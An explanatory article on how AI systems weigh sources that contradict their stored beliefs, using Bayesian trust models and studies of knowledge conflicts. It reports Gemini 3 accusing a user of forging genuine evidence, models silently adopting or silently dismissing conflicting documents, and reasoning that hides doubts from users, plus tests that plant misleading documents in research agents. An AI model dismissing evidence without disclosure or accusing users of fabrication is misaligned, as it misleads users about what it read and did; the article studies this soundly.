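# Circular Trust in Sources: How AI Systems Weigh Evidence That Contradicts Their Beliefs

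## What it means for an AI system to trust a source

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a body of text that stops at some date. Anything later has to reach them through their input, as a user's upload, a web page or a search result, and some of it will contradict what they learned. The model must then settle, in effect, how far to believe the document, and that depends a good deal on how far it trusts the source. The trust has to come from somewhere. A model might distrust a source because the source contradicts it, and then dismiss the contradiction because it distrusts the source. That pattern, in which a belief protects itself, is circular source trust. ("Belief", for a model, is shorthand for the answer it gives and the probability it puts on that answer.)

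A well-known apparent example dates from November 2025, when Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, had access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its public release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's training data apparently ran only through 2024, and the model maintained that it was still 2024. Karpathy told it that the date was 17 November 2025 and supplied news articles, images and Google search results as proof. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reprints Karpathy's account of the replies. The model accused him of faking the material with generative AI, argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made, and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as evidence of forgery. Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, the model looked up the news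 itself and accepted the date, writing "My internal clock was wrong" in a reply that BusinessGhana quotes.

This reasoning looks circular. If the year is 2024, an article dated 2025 cannot be genuine, and an article judged fake gives no reason to revise the year. The same reasoning then rules out the next article. The model also found signs of forgery in the details of genuine thumbnails and Wikipedia entries, which suggests that it had judged them fake before it found the signs.

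On a more charitable reading, some doubt was reasonable, and the model's mistake was to be certain. Users do try to trick chatbots, and Karpathy supplied all the evidence himself. Someone who forges one article could forge ten, so the tenth adds little to the first. Until the model had the search tool, it had no source of outside information that the user did not control. It could have answered that it had no means of telling what year it was. Karpathy also suspected that the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) was stale, in which case the old date may have come partly from the prompt and not only from training. One man's account of one conversation cannot settle which reading is right.

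### What a model has stored and what it reads

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store whatever factual knowledge the model keeps from training. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) calls this parametric knowledge and contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which is everything in the model's input, including the user's prompt, the earlier conversation and any documents a tool has fetched.

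Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, joins the two by answering a question with the help of documents fetched for it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method with a model of 400 million parameters and a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever picks the handful of passages that best match the question, and the model reads each one alongside the question. In one version of the system the probability of an answer y to a question x is

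p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the fetched passages z. The second factor is the probability of the answer given that passage. The first is the weight of the passage, and it comes from the retriever, whose training taught it to find passages that contain answers to questions. It is a measure of relevance. Nothing in the formula stands for the chance that a passage is false, and with Wikipedia as the only source there was perhaps little call for such a term. On the open web there is. The stored knowledge also stays active while the model reads. On one set of questions the system of Lewis and colleagues still gave the right answer 11.8% of the time when no fetched passage contained it.

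RAG in this simple form retrieves once and then answers, while a research agent works over many steps. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such systems, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) gives a more formal definition, in which the agent repeatedly uses three actions (search, fetch a page, stop) to build a pool of evidence, then generates a report from the question and the pool. It grades the report on its grounding in the pool, its consistency across the sources in the pool and its completeness as an answer to the question. None of these grades measures whether the pool itself is accurate, so an agent that took in a false document and reported it faithfully could do well on all three. The agent therefore has to assess trust earlier, when it decides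 what enters the pool and how much each item counts.

A contradiction between any of these pieces of knowledge is a knowledge conflict. Xu and colleagues distinguish a context-memory conflict, between a document and the model's parametric knowledge, from an inter-context conflict, between two documents. An older survey, *Trends in Integration of Knowledge and Large Language Models* (2023), makes the same distinction but calls the two "internal" and "external". In Xu and colleagues' third type, a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes. This involves no outside source, so it raises no question of trust. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still uses this division.

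Xu and colleagues give two main causes of context-memory conflicts. The world may have changed since training, or the document may contain misinformation. The model should accept the document in the first case and keep its own belief in the second, but both cases look the same to it because each presents a text that contradicts its memory. Karpathy's articles reflected changes since Gemini 3's training, but the model treated them as misinformation.

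### Reliability and credibility

A source's reliability is how often it is right, and its credibility is how reliable the model judges it to be. A model may find a fraudulent site highly credible, or it may doubt a reliable source, as Gemini 3 did when it gave almost no credibility to the real Wikipedia entries that Karpathy showed it.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) takes the notion of source credibility from research on human communication, where it means an attitude towards the entity a message comes from. A reader can also find the message itself more or less believable, whoever sent it, and the two are hard to separate in practice. To separate them, the paper uses conflicts about fictional people, buildings and events, each with two equally plausible versions of some attribute, such as a date of birth. The model has no stored belief about the matter and no reason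 to prefer either version, so any preference that appears when the researchers add source names must come from the names.

Reliability is also hard to measure. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, use 132 real news sites and take each site's reliability from a composite of existing rating systems. The rating systems broadly agree, but the composite is still a judgement about the sites rather than a count of how many of their claims turned out to be true. It also gives each site a single number, although a source's reliability may vary by subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a drug-information site, which is more reliable on medicines than on films.

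### Stating, weighing and disclosing

"The model trusts this source" can refer to at least three kinds of behaviour. A model can state how credible a source is, give the source's claim more or less weight in its own answer, or tell the user that it disagrees with the source. These behaviours are inconsistent with each other often enough that evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Statements are the easiest to collect, because a researcher need only ask. Weight takes an experiment. Ashkinaze and colleagues put a question with a numerical answer to a model and record its reply, the prior. They then tell the model that a certain source gave a different figure, ask what it thinks now, and record the posterior. The size of the change is the measure of weight. They also describe the update with a simple rule:

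posterior = prior + α · (claim − prior)

Suppose a model first answers 40, is told that a newspaper gave 60, and changes its answer to 45. It has moved a quarter of the way to the newspaper's figure, so α is 0.25. With α = 0 it would have stayed at 40, and with α = 1 it would have moved to 60.

A small α can mean that the model distrusts the newspaper, or that it trusts the newspaper but is very confident in its own answer of 40. α also can't measure trust when the source agrees with the model, because a model that answers 60 and is then told 60 has nothing to change. Keeping the question and the claim fixed and changing only the source's name isolates the effect of the source. Schuster and colleagues do this by showing a model two contradictory tables without sources, recording the probability it gives each answer, then attaching a source to each table and recording the change. If naming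 a government agency as the source of one table and a private person as the source of the other raises the probability of the first table's answer from 50% to 62%, the effect of the names is 12 percentage points.

The same team also asked the models which of two sources they would rate as more credible, and compared the replies with the shifts in their answers. In 139 of 195 comparisons (13 models, 15 pairs of source types or features), the stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour and significantly stronger. In 38, both were significant but in opposite directions. A model's stated rating therefore usually shows which source it trusts more, but it is a poor guide to how much more, and in about one in five comparisons it indicates the wrong source.

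A gap between what a model says about trusting sources and the weight it gives them can also have two causes, which need different fixes. The model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or it may judge well and then fail to use that judgement. Ashkinaze and colleagues separate the two by having the model rate each source before it updates its beliefs. They compare these ratings with outside reliability scores to detect the first failure, and with the model's updates to detect the second.

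Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Choosing a Side is not Enough* that earlier work asked which side of a conflict a model takes and neglected whether it tells the user about the conflict. They began with 150 exam-style questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept the 86 that were suitable for building a conflict and that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The accuracy requirement matters because a document cannot contradict knowledge that a model does not have. For each question, they generated a document supporting a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test that used these documents and two older sets of conflicts, only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, though every prompt contained one.

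Luo and colleagues name two errors. In silent adoption, the model follows a false document without mentioning that it conflicts with the model's stored answer. In flagged adoption, the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. A model can also keep its stored answer without mentioning that a document contradicted it. This case is the most troublesome for the study of circular trust, because the user never learns that the model dismissed the document.

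Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users often do not see it. In the multiple-choice test, Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict substantially more often in that reasoning than in their explanations to the user, while Claude did the reverse. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes Alice Blair, a newsletter writer who asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a non-fiction piece about recent events in AI. The model's reasoning treated the piece as fiction set in an imagined November 2025, but its reply gave the edits without mentioning this.

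Access to search does not cure the habit either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's account from February 2026, includes the question of who leads the US Department of War. The model searched, and its reasoning described the news pages it found as "throwing up red flags" and suggestive of satire or an alternate reality. It then gave the correct name, straight from the news. In that one response the stated credibility was low, the weight was close to full, and the disclosure was nil. It also takes some of the neatness out of Karpathy's story, where search seemed to settle everything. Search may change what a model answers more than it changes what the model writes about its sources in private. (Even the reasoning is an imperfect record, since models do not always put into words what influenced them.)

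Experiments on research agents mostly measure how much weight the agents give evidence at the end of a long process. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) plants a misleading document in an agent's material and counts the final reports that endorse its false conclusion. An agent that wrote down doubts along the way but still endorsed the conclusion counts the same as one that never doubted it. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) first elicits agents' beliefs about a question, then gives them identical data and compares their conclusions. These agents are judging a data set rather than a publisher, but the worry is still that prior beliefs decide how much the evidence counts.

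### Three possible bases of trust

A model's trust in a source could depend on whether the source agrees with what the model already believes, on how reliable the source actually is, or on how reliable it looks. An official-sounding name, a formal layout or a confident tone can make a source look reliable whether or not it is.

In ordinary use, a source's agreement with the model, its quality and its appearance are hard to separate. A model whose beliefs are mostly true will find that reliable sources mostly agree with it, and reliable sources tend to look professional. Knowing that a model prefers good newspapers to anonymous posts therefore does little to explain why. An experimenter has to change one thing at a time. If the experimenter replaces a report's claim with one the model already accepts, but keeps the newspaper and layout the same, the agreement account predicts that the model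 will trust the newspaper more. If the experimenter attributes the same claim to a newspaper with a worse record but an equally respectable name, only the quality account predicts that trust will fall. Rewriting a social media post as a scientific article, without changing the claim or its author, tests whether appearance affects trust.

Gemini 3's reversal fits none of these perfectly. The news it found through search and Karpathy's articles both contradicted its stored date, so agreement alone cannot explain why it accepted the news and rejected the articles. The news came by a different route, which might count as a difference in quality, because a search engine is harder to fake than an upload, or in appearance, because the text was labelled as a tool's output.

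Agreement is also the hardest of the three to judge as a fault, because trust should depend partly on agreement. For example, if an almanac lists the Moon's distance as 400 kilometres, readers have good reason to doubt its tide tables.

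## When a surprising claim is a good reason to doubt its source

Anyone who doubts that almanac's tide tables is using one claim to judge the source of others. The Moon's distance is an easy case because the reader knows that the almanac is wrong. More often the reader is only fairly sure, and has to allow that the source may be right. A surprising claim then leaves both the matter itself and the source's reliability in doubt, and the reader has to revise both from a single report. ("Reader" here means whoever receives the report, human or language model, which leaves the word "model" free for the mathematics.)

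### Bayes' rule with a doubtful source

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) · P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of H, and P(H | E) is its posterior probability given evidence E. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing E. Evidence lowers belief in H when it is more likely if H is false than if H is true, and the larger the ratio of the first probability to the second, the further belief falls.

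When the evidence is a report, the likelihood ratio depends on how reliable the source is. A source that is always right would deny H only if H were false, so its denial would prove H false. A source that guesses is as likely to deny H when it is true as when it is false, so its denial should not change the reader's belief in H. A reader who does not know how reliable the source is has to average over the possibilities.

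This is where surprise starts to affect trust. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. Genuine requests of this kind are so rare that the request itself suggests a scam. If the reader trusted the email completely, its overall rarity would not matter, and only the ratio in Bayes' rule would count. Noor and Yang prove that an otherwise Bayesian reader for whom rarity does matter behaves as if it had a degree of trust τ in the source and worked out the chance of each report as

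τ · (chance if the source is what it seems) + (1 − τ) · (chance if it is something else)

Such a reader makes no error of reasoning. It just isn't sure where the report came from.

### A source that either knows or guesses

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, proposed a very simple model of this doubt. They designed it for scientific instruments, but it works equally well for witnesses and websites. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one answers at random, with the same chance of giving a particular answer whether or not that answer is true. The reader does not know which kind of source it has, and before the report it treats the truth of H and the reliability of the source as independent.

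Suppose the reader believes H at 0.95 and thinks it 0.80 likely that the source is reliable. An unreliable source would deny H half the time. The source now denies H. There are four possible situations:

| Situation | Probability before the report | Chance of a denial | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, source reliable | 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, source unreliable | 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
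| H false, source reliable | 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| H false, source unreliable | 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

The products add up to 0.14, which is P(E), the chance of a denial. The denial rules out the situation in the top row, which the reader had thought by far the most likely, so the probabilities of the remaining three must now add up to 1. The source is reliable in only one of them, so trust falls to 0.04 / 0.14, or about 0.29. H is also true in only one of them, so belief in H falls to 0.095 / 0.14, or about 0.68.

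The reader has to lower both its belief in H and its trust in the source. If it kept H at 0.95 and lowered only its trust, it would treat the denial as no evidence against H, even though it had thought the source four times as likely to be reliable as not. If it lowered only its belief, it would ignore its own estimate that a reliable source had a 5% chance of denying H and a guesser had a 50% chance.

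If the source had agreed with H instead, trust would have risen to 0.76 / 0.86, or about 0.88, and belief in H to above 0.99. This gain in trust is much smaller than the loss after a denial because the reader expected agreement. Weighted by their chances (0.86 for agreement, 0.14 for denial), the two levels of trust average 0.80, the level the reader started with, so before hearing the source the reader should expect no change in its trust on average.

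Noor and Yang show that a doubting reader can follow Bayes' rule throughout and still display a form of confirmation bias, trusting a source more when it agrees and less when it disagrees. So a language model's reasoning is not necessarily circular just because it trusts a source less after a contradiction. To judge that, one has to check how far its trust fell and whether its belief weakened too.

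In this model, a surprising claim lowers a reader's trust in its source only if the reader thinks the claim is less likely to be true than an unreliable source would be to make it. When a newspaper reports a winning lottery number, that number has a prior probability of perhaps one in a million. But a careless newspaper that printed a random number would have had the same chance of printing that one, so the report is no reason to trust the paper less. A reader who thought the paper 80% likely to be reliable should end up about 80% sure of the number.

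### Sources that are systematically wrong

A reliable source in the Bovens–Hartmann model never makes a mistake. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) point out in *Formal models of source reliability* that a source that asserts H once and denies it once therefore cannot be reliable in this sense, and trust in it drops to zero however high it was before. This is awkward for the model because good newspapers sometimes contradict themselves.

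Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, used a model with degrees of reliability. Let x be the chance that the source reports the truth. It runs from 1 for a source that is always right, through 0.5 for a guesser, down to 0 for a source that is always wrong. The reader spreads its probability over all these values. When the source denies H, the reader multiplies the weight on each x by the chance that such a source would have denied it,

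x · P(not H) + (1 − x) · P(H)

and rescales the weights so that they again add up to 1. For its belief in H the reader needs only the average of x before the report, here called m:

P(H | denial) = (1 − m) · P(H) / [(1 − m) · P(H) + m · P(not H)]

The source in the worked example had a 0.80 chance of always being right and a 0.20 chance of guessing, so it would be right 90% of the time overall. With m = 0.90 and a prior of 0.95, Olsson's formula also lowers belief in H to 0.68.

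Trust falls much less in Olsson's model. If the reader starts with a spread of reliability values that favours very reliable sources and averages 0.90 (a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1), the denial lowers the average only to about 0.85. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the chance that the source's next report is right drops from 0.90 to 0.64. The results differ because a good source in Olsson's model can make occasional mistakes, whereas in Bovens and Hartmann's a single mistake shows that the source is guessing. The fall from 0.80 to 0.29 is therefore partly a product of that idealisation, although trust falls in both models.

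The two models also treat very bad sources differently. The worst source in the Bovens–Hartmann model is a guesser, whose denial of H would leave belief in H at 0.95. In Olsson's model, a denial from a source that the reader expects to be right only one time in five would *raise* belief in H to about 0.99. Merdes and colleagues call such a source anti-reliable. It is useful to represent these sources because some exist, but a reader who wrongly takes an honest source for a liar will count each of its corrections as further support for the belief it was meant to correct.

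### Whether people revise their trust this way

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether people draw conclusions about a source from one claim. In one experiment, 131 people, recruited largely through Lund University mailing lists, read short texts about six sources. One was Michael, described to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict. Participants rated each source's reliability from 0 to 10, read a claim the source had made, and rated the source again. Some saw claims that most people would expect (the best remedy for a severe cough is lots to drink), and others saw unexpected ones (the best remedy is valium).

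Expected claims raised the ratings by an average of 0.45 points and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12, both clear effects. When the team repeated the experiment with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, expected claims again raised ratings, by 0.51. Unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.20, and plausible values for the change ranged from −0.64 to +0.22, so the repeat doesn't show whether unexpected claims lower ratings.

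One possible reason is that the second group found the claims less surprising. In parallel experiments, similar participants rated how convincing the claims were before they heard who had made them. The unexpected claims averaged 2.96 out of 10 in the Lund sample but 4.31 on Mechanical Turk. Both formal models predict that readers lose little trust in a source when they find its claim almost as likely to be true as false.

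In a further experiment, 416 people read that Michael had told someone about a cough remedy and later said that a new medicine called Fluentem could prevent heart attacks and strokes. They rated only the claim about Fluentem. Those who had first read an expected claim about the cough remedy found the Fluentem claim more convincing, by 0.64 points, than those who had read an unexpected one. Like the almanac reader, participants used one claim to judge the source and then used that judgment to assess the next claim, even though the experiment never mentioned reliability. A third group saw no first claim, but comparisons with that group were inconclusive, so the experiment does not show whether the difference came from the good first impression or the bad one.

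In the parallel experiments, people also found a claim *less* convincing after hearing it from an unreliable source, by 0.72 points in one sample and 1.73 in the other. Olsson's model allows for this, unlike Bovens and Hartmann's. Collins and colleagues compare it to hearing a used-car dealer praise one car over another and then preferring the other. But one item had a drug addict recommending valium, and for that item at least, people may have been reacting to the addict's obvious motive. The ratings show that people adjust trust in the direction the models predict, but because they aren't probabilities, they can't show whether people adjust it by the right amount.

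Language models also draw conclusions about a source from what it says. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a reliable informant had less influence on every tested model's beliefs about natural matters when the informant credited its forecasts to a spirit instead of a measuring post, even though the recorded forecasts were the same. GPT-5 and DeepSeek penalised spirits more than intuition, while Haiku and Qwen penalised the two about equally, perhaps because nobody can check either method. Whether the informant deserved this penalty is debatable, since the record already showed how accurate its forecasts were.

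### What the inference needs

The figures of 0.29 and 0.68 are only as accurate as their inputs. First, the prior has to be calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the claims the reader believes at 0.95 are true. Suppose there are 1,000 such claims, and each draws a report from a source like the one in the example. On average, 140 of the reports will be denials. Guessers wrongly deny a true claim in 95 cases, reliable sources correctly deny a false one in 40, and guessers correctly deny a false one by luck in 5. So 40 of the 140 denials, or 29%, come from reliable sources, and in 95 of them, or 68%, the reader's belief was right. The 40 reliable sources lose trust they deserved to keep because the reader cannot tell them from the 100 guessers.

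There is good reason to doubt that language models meet this condition. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than the base models they come from. It also finds them overconfident in their own answers in particular, the ones a conflicting document challenges. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a study of one narrow task, stated confidence was not a useful sign of whether an answer was correct for five of six leading models.

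Simulations by Merdes and colleagues suggest that how accurately readers judge a source depends heavily on their prior belief in the hypothesis it reports on. The researchers gave simulated readers ten reports from one source and compared each reader's final trust with the source's actual reliability. Readers using Olsson's model ended up close to the actual reliability only when their prior matched the true base rate of the hypothesis (how often hypotheses of that kind are true), and mainly when that rate was near 0 or 1.

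The reader also needs a sound guess at how unreliable sources behave. The example assumed that they deny H half the time, which is reasonable if they answer a yes-or-no question at random. But suppose H names the holder of some office, and an unreliable source picks one of eleven plausible names at random. It will then deny H ten times out of eleven, and a denial lowers trust to 0.18 and belief in H only to 0.78. Now suppose instead that most bad websites copy older pages, so they repeat the familiar name and deny H only one time in twenty. A denial is then no more likely from a bad site than from a good one, so trust stays at 0.80 and belief in H falls to 0.19. The starting belief, the starting trust and the report are the same in both cases, so the different results come entirely from the assumption about how unreliable sources behave.

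Even when a prompt states how reliable a source is, language models do not weigh that information well. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave Qwen and Gemma models hints from sources of stated accuracy, on questions where a random guess would be right 25% of the time. A hint from a source that is right 25% of the time carries no information, and a hint from a less accurate source is evidence against the hinted answer. On average, both models still moved towards the hinted answer in both cases. Similarly, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that language models adjust their confidence much as Bayesian theory requires when the evidence is true, but depart from the theory with other kinds of evidence.

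Finally, each report may count only once. The 0.68 already reflects the chance that the source is a guesser, so a reader who weighs the same denial again with the lowered trust of 0.29 counts it twice. The initial trust of 0.80 must also have a basis independent of H. Bovens and Hartmann defend their independence assumption as plausible as long as the reader's grounds for trusting the instrument do not depend on the hypothesis. That defence does not apply if the reader trusted a website at 0.80 because it had always asserted H.

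Sources can take advantage of readers who trust them more when they confirm what the readers already believe. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) models news outlets whose customers judge quality this way. The outlets have an incentive to slant their reports towards customers' existing beliefs, even though this can leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant when customers also get independent evidence of the truth.

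### An outdated belief

A belief that was true during training but has since become false is a hard test, because the source that contradicts it is right. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama 2 model whose training data ended in September 2022. Asked who governed Pennsylvania in 2024, it answered Wolf, but the right answer was Shapiro. Suppose the model gave Wolf a probability of 0.95 and then read a good news site that named Shapiro. With the other figures as before, its belief in Wolf would fall to 0.68, which is too small a drop to change its answer. Its trust in the site would also fall, to 0.29, even though the site was right.

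If a second site, independent of the first and equally trusted at the start, also denied that Wolf was governor, the reader's belief that he was would fall to 0.19. Trust in both sites would then be 0.72, so the first would have regained most of what it had lost. Madsen and colleagues, who studied how people judge sources with a shared background, describe this U-shaped change in trust as a prediction of the Bovens–Hartmann model when sources support an unlikely claim. A strong prior therefore doesn't prevent correction in the long run, provided that the reader consults other sources and the sources have not copied from one another.

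Most of the damage comes from starting with a belief of 0.95 in Wolf. A model trained in 2022 should have allowed for the chance that the governor had changed by 2024. Suppose that only 60% of such answers were still true. A reader that allowed for this would start at 0.60. The same rule, applied to the first news site's report, would then give a good result, with belief in Wolf falling to 0.14 and trust in the site falling only from 0.80 to 0.76.

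A model's confidence is a poor guide to which of its facts are out of date. Elbadry and colleagues tested six small open models on 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. When the models named a former holder of the post, they were on average less certain than when they were right, but they still gave 31% of these outdated answers with more confidence than the median correct one. Given one changed fact and one unchanged fact, standard measures of uncertainty ranked the changed one as more doubtful about half the time, no better than chance.

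The models' internal activations nevertheless contained this information. A simple classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained on them made the same comparison correctly 83% to 95% of the time. The models seem to use this signal little when they answer, since removing it changed fewer than 10% of the answers in the three models where the team tried it. A system that used the signal could lower its prior before opening the document. A rougher correction needs only the training cutoff, some idea of how often a post changes hands, and today's date, which Gemini 3 lacked.

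## How trust becomes circular

The news site that named Shapiro lost most of the reader's trust for giving the right answer, yet the reader had not reasoned in a circle. Its belief in Wolf fell at the same time, and a second site could have corrected it. Circular reasoning takes one further move. With B for any belief the reader holds, it goes like this:

1. The reader is confident of B.
2. A source denies B.
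3. A reliable source would probably not deny B, so the reader lowers its trust in the source.
4. A source with so little trust deserves little weight, so the reader dismisses the denial.
5. B survives at nearly its old strength.
6. The reader uses B to judge the next source that speaks about it.

Lowering trust in a source after a surprising denial is sound, and giving little weight to a source one hardly trusts is generally sound too. The mistake is in step 4, where the reader weighs the denial using the trust it has just lowered instead of the trust it had before the source spoke. The lowered trust is itself a product of B, so using it to discount the denial means using B to defend B. The reader can still use B to judge the next source, provided it has first weakened B by the right amount.

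Trust in a source is circular when it depends on whether the source agrees with a belief, B, and the reader then uses that trust or distrust to defend B. Both conditions are necessary. A reader who distrusts a site for denying B and then doubts its tide tables is not reasoning in a circle, and neither is one who dismisses the denial because the site has often been wrong about other things. Circular trust can also favour a source, as when a reader trusts a site because it repeats B and then cites it as support for B.

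Trust can become circular through double counting. It can also become circular when a reader starts with a wrong belief and never tests it against anything outside their own opinion. The belief can then survive even if their arithmetic is perfect.

### Counting one report twice

In *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, the economists Hsiaw and Cheng (2016) call the mistake in step 4 "pre-screening". People who pre-screen first use an expert's signals to decide how credible the expert is, then use the same signals again, weighted by that credibility, to form their beliefs.

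In the earlier example, a denial lowered belief in H from 0.95 to 0.68 and trust in the source from 0.80 to 0.29. A pre-screener also works out the 0.29, but then goes back to its original 0.95 and asks how far a denial from a source with a trust of 0.29 should move it. Such a source would deny H with a chance of 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 0.36 if H were true, and 0.29 + 0.36 ≈ 0.64 if H were false (the rounding makes no difference here). So

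P(H | denial) = (0.95 × 0.36) / (0.95 × 0.36 + 0.05 × 0.64) ≈ 0.91

The reader has barely moved. If it also takes a new figure for trust from this second calculation, trust falls again, to about 0.04.

The error also shows in how much weight the reader gives the report. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that in the Bovens–Hartmann model this weight depends on how far the reader trusted the source beforehand and on how unreliable sources behave, not on how strongly the reader believed H. In the example, a denial is nine times as likely if H is false as if H is true, so a reader should multiply its odds against H by nine whether it starts with a credence in H of 0.95 or 0.05. Pre-screening changes the multiplier to 1.8 for the reader who starts at 0.95 and to about 16 for the one who starts at 0.05, so the same report counts for about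 nine times as much with the reader who already agreed with it.

If a second, independent source also denies H, correct updating lowers belief to 0.19, while a pre-screener that deals with each report in turn is still at 0.82. The pre-screener's belief falls to 0.53 after a third denial and 0.12 after a fourth, so its correction comes about two reports late. Double counting alone delays correction without preventing it, as long as every new source starts with a trust of 0.80. But a reader may well extend its distrust of one news site to the next. If the second site starts with a trust of 0.29, its denial lowers the pre-screener's belief only from 0.91 to 0.90.

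These figures simplify Hsiaw and Cheng's model, in which an expert can send a series of signals, but the error is the same. Noor and Yang likewise describe the model's agents as using Bayes' rule to assess the experts and then departing from it when they update their beliefs about the world. The simplification does hide that the result depends on when the reader rates its sources. A pre-screener that hears both denials before rating either source ends at 0.33, not 0.82. The timing makes no difference for a correct updater.

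The order of the sources also matters. Suppose two pre-screeners both start at 0.50 on H and trust two sources equally, at 0.80. One source asserts H and the other denies it. The pre-screener that reads the assertion first moves to 0.90, and the one that reads the denial first moves to 0.10. Each then finds the second report surprising, so it trusts that source less and discounts the report. The first pre-screener ends at 0.78 and the other at 0.22, whereas correct updating would return both to 0.50. Hsiaw and Cheng derive this kind of lasting disagreement among people who share the same starting beliefs, information and faulty updating rule. In their account, people who disagree about the facts will also tend to disagree about which experts are credible.

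An experiment in *Asymmetric Failure of Bayesian Updating and the Echo Chamber Effect*, a master's thesis by a different Cheng (2020), suggests that people make a closely related mistake even when they have no stake in the answer. In it, 123 students in Taiwan saw two digital urns, each holding balls numbered 1 to 100. The computer drew two balls from a student's assigned urn and showed only one of them. For some urns it always showed the larger ball, and for others the smaller. The student estimated the chance that the urn followed the "larger" rule, then saw another participant's estimate, which had a 50% chance of being about the same urn.

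Suppose a student sees ball 80, which should put the estimate at about 0.80, and then learns that the other participant said 0.20. By Bayes' rule, this conflict lowers the probability that they drew from the same urn only from 50% to about 39%, so the student should still lower their own estimate to about 0.67. Students who saw conflicting information departed further from Bayes' rule than those who saw agreement, and they erred toward treating the other estimate as irrelevant. The effect remained when Cheng allowed for the possibility that they thought other participants were answering at random. The students were unsure whether the other estimate was relevant, not whether it was reliable, so this isn't a direct test of pre-screening. But ideology can hardly explain the bias, since the task was about numbered balls.

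### Trust revised by outcomes or by opinion

A reader can avoid the circle by checking a source against what happened. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compared this with judging evidence by one's own expectations. It simulated otherwise optimal agents that didn't know how good their evidence was and had to estimate its quality in one of these two ways. Misjudging the evidence did not always lead to false beliefs, but under some conditions no strategy helped.

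von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, explain the difference with a pregnancy test. Anyone who can compare its results with who later turned out to be pregnant can work out how often it is right. A reader of news or testimony often never learns the outcome, and has to judge the source by how well its reports match what the reader currently believes. This is belief-based trust. Olsson's model works this way.

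Von Sydow and colleagues called the 2018 results for that model "disastrous". Each simulated agent started with a trust of 0.66 and received ten pieces of evidence. Agents that revised their trust ended up about as accurate as agents that never revised it, and somewhat less accurate when the source was good. Revising trust helped when the agents' prior matched the true base rate of the hypothesis, but errors remained large across much of the range tested.

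One reason is how the model handles a series of reports. After a source denies H, belief in H and trust in the source are no longer independent, because the source is probably reliable if H is false and probably unreliable if H is true. Olsson's model stores a single probability for H and a distribution for trust, but it discards this dependence before the next report. The table follows a reader who starts with a belief of 0.95 in H and hears the same source deny it four times. Trust starts from the beta distribution with parameters 2 and 1 that von Sydow and colleagues used. The last column keeps the dependence and assumes that the source investigates H anew before each report.

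| Denials so far | Belief in H, Olsson's model | Average reliability, Olsson's model | Belief in H, connection kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.67 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.52 | 0.905 |
| 2 | 0.896 | 0.43 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.919 | 0.37 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.951 | 0.31 | 0.792 |

By the second denial, the reader expects the source to be wrong more often than right. From then on each denial counts in favour of H, and after four of them the reader is as sure of H as when it began. Each step follows the formula, but the reader double counts between steps, because it judges the source again using a belief that already reflects the source's earlier reports, as if that belief were independent of the source.

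von Sydow and colleagues then looked for something better to say about belief-based trust, and partly found it. They simulated networks of 50 agents trying to learn a hypothesis that was in fact true. Some agents heard only from the world, while others could also hear from their neighbours. With evidence that was right 66% of the time, agents that talked to each other and revised their trust were well ahead after 20 steps. Agents that talked but kept their trust fixed later overtook them, because in some runs the trust-revisers split into camps with opposite beliefs and stayed that way. When the evidence was very reliable there was no such split, and revising trust simply got the agents to the truth sooner.

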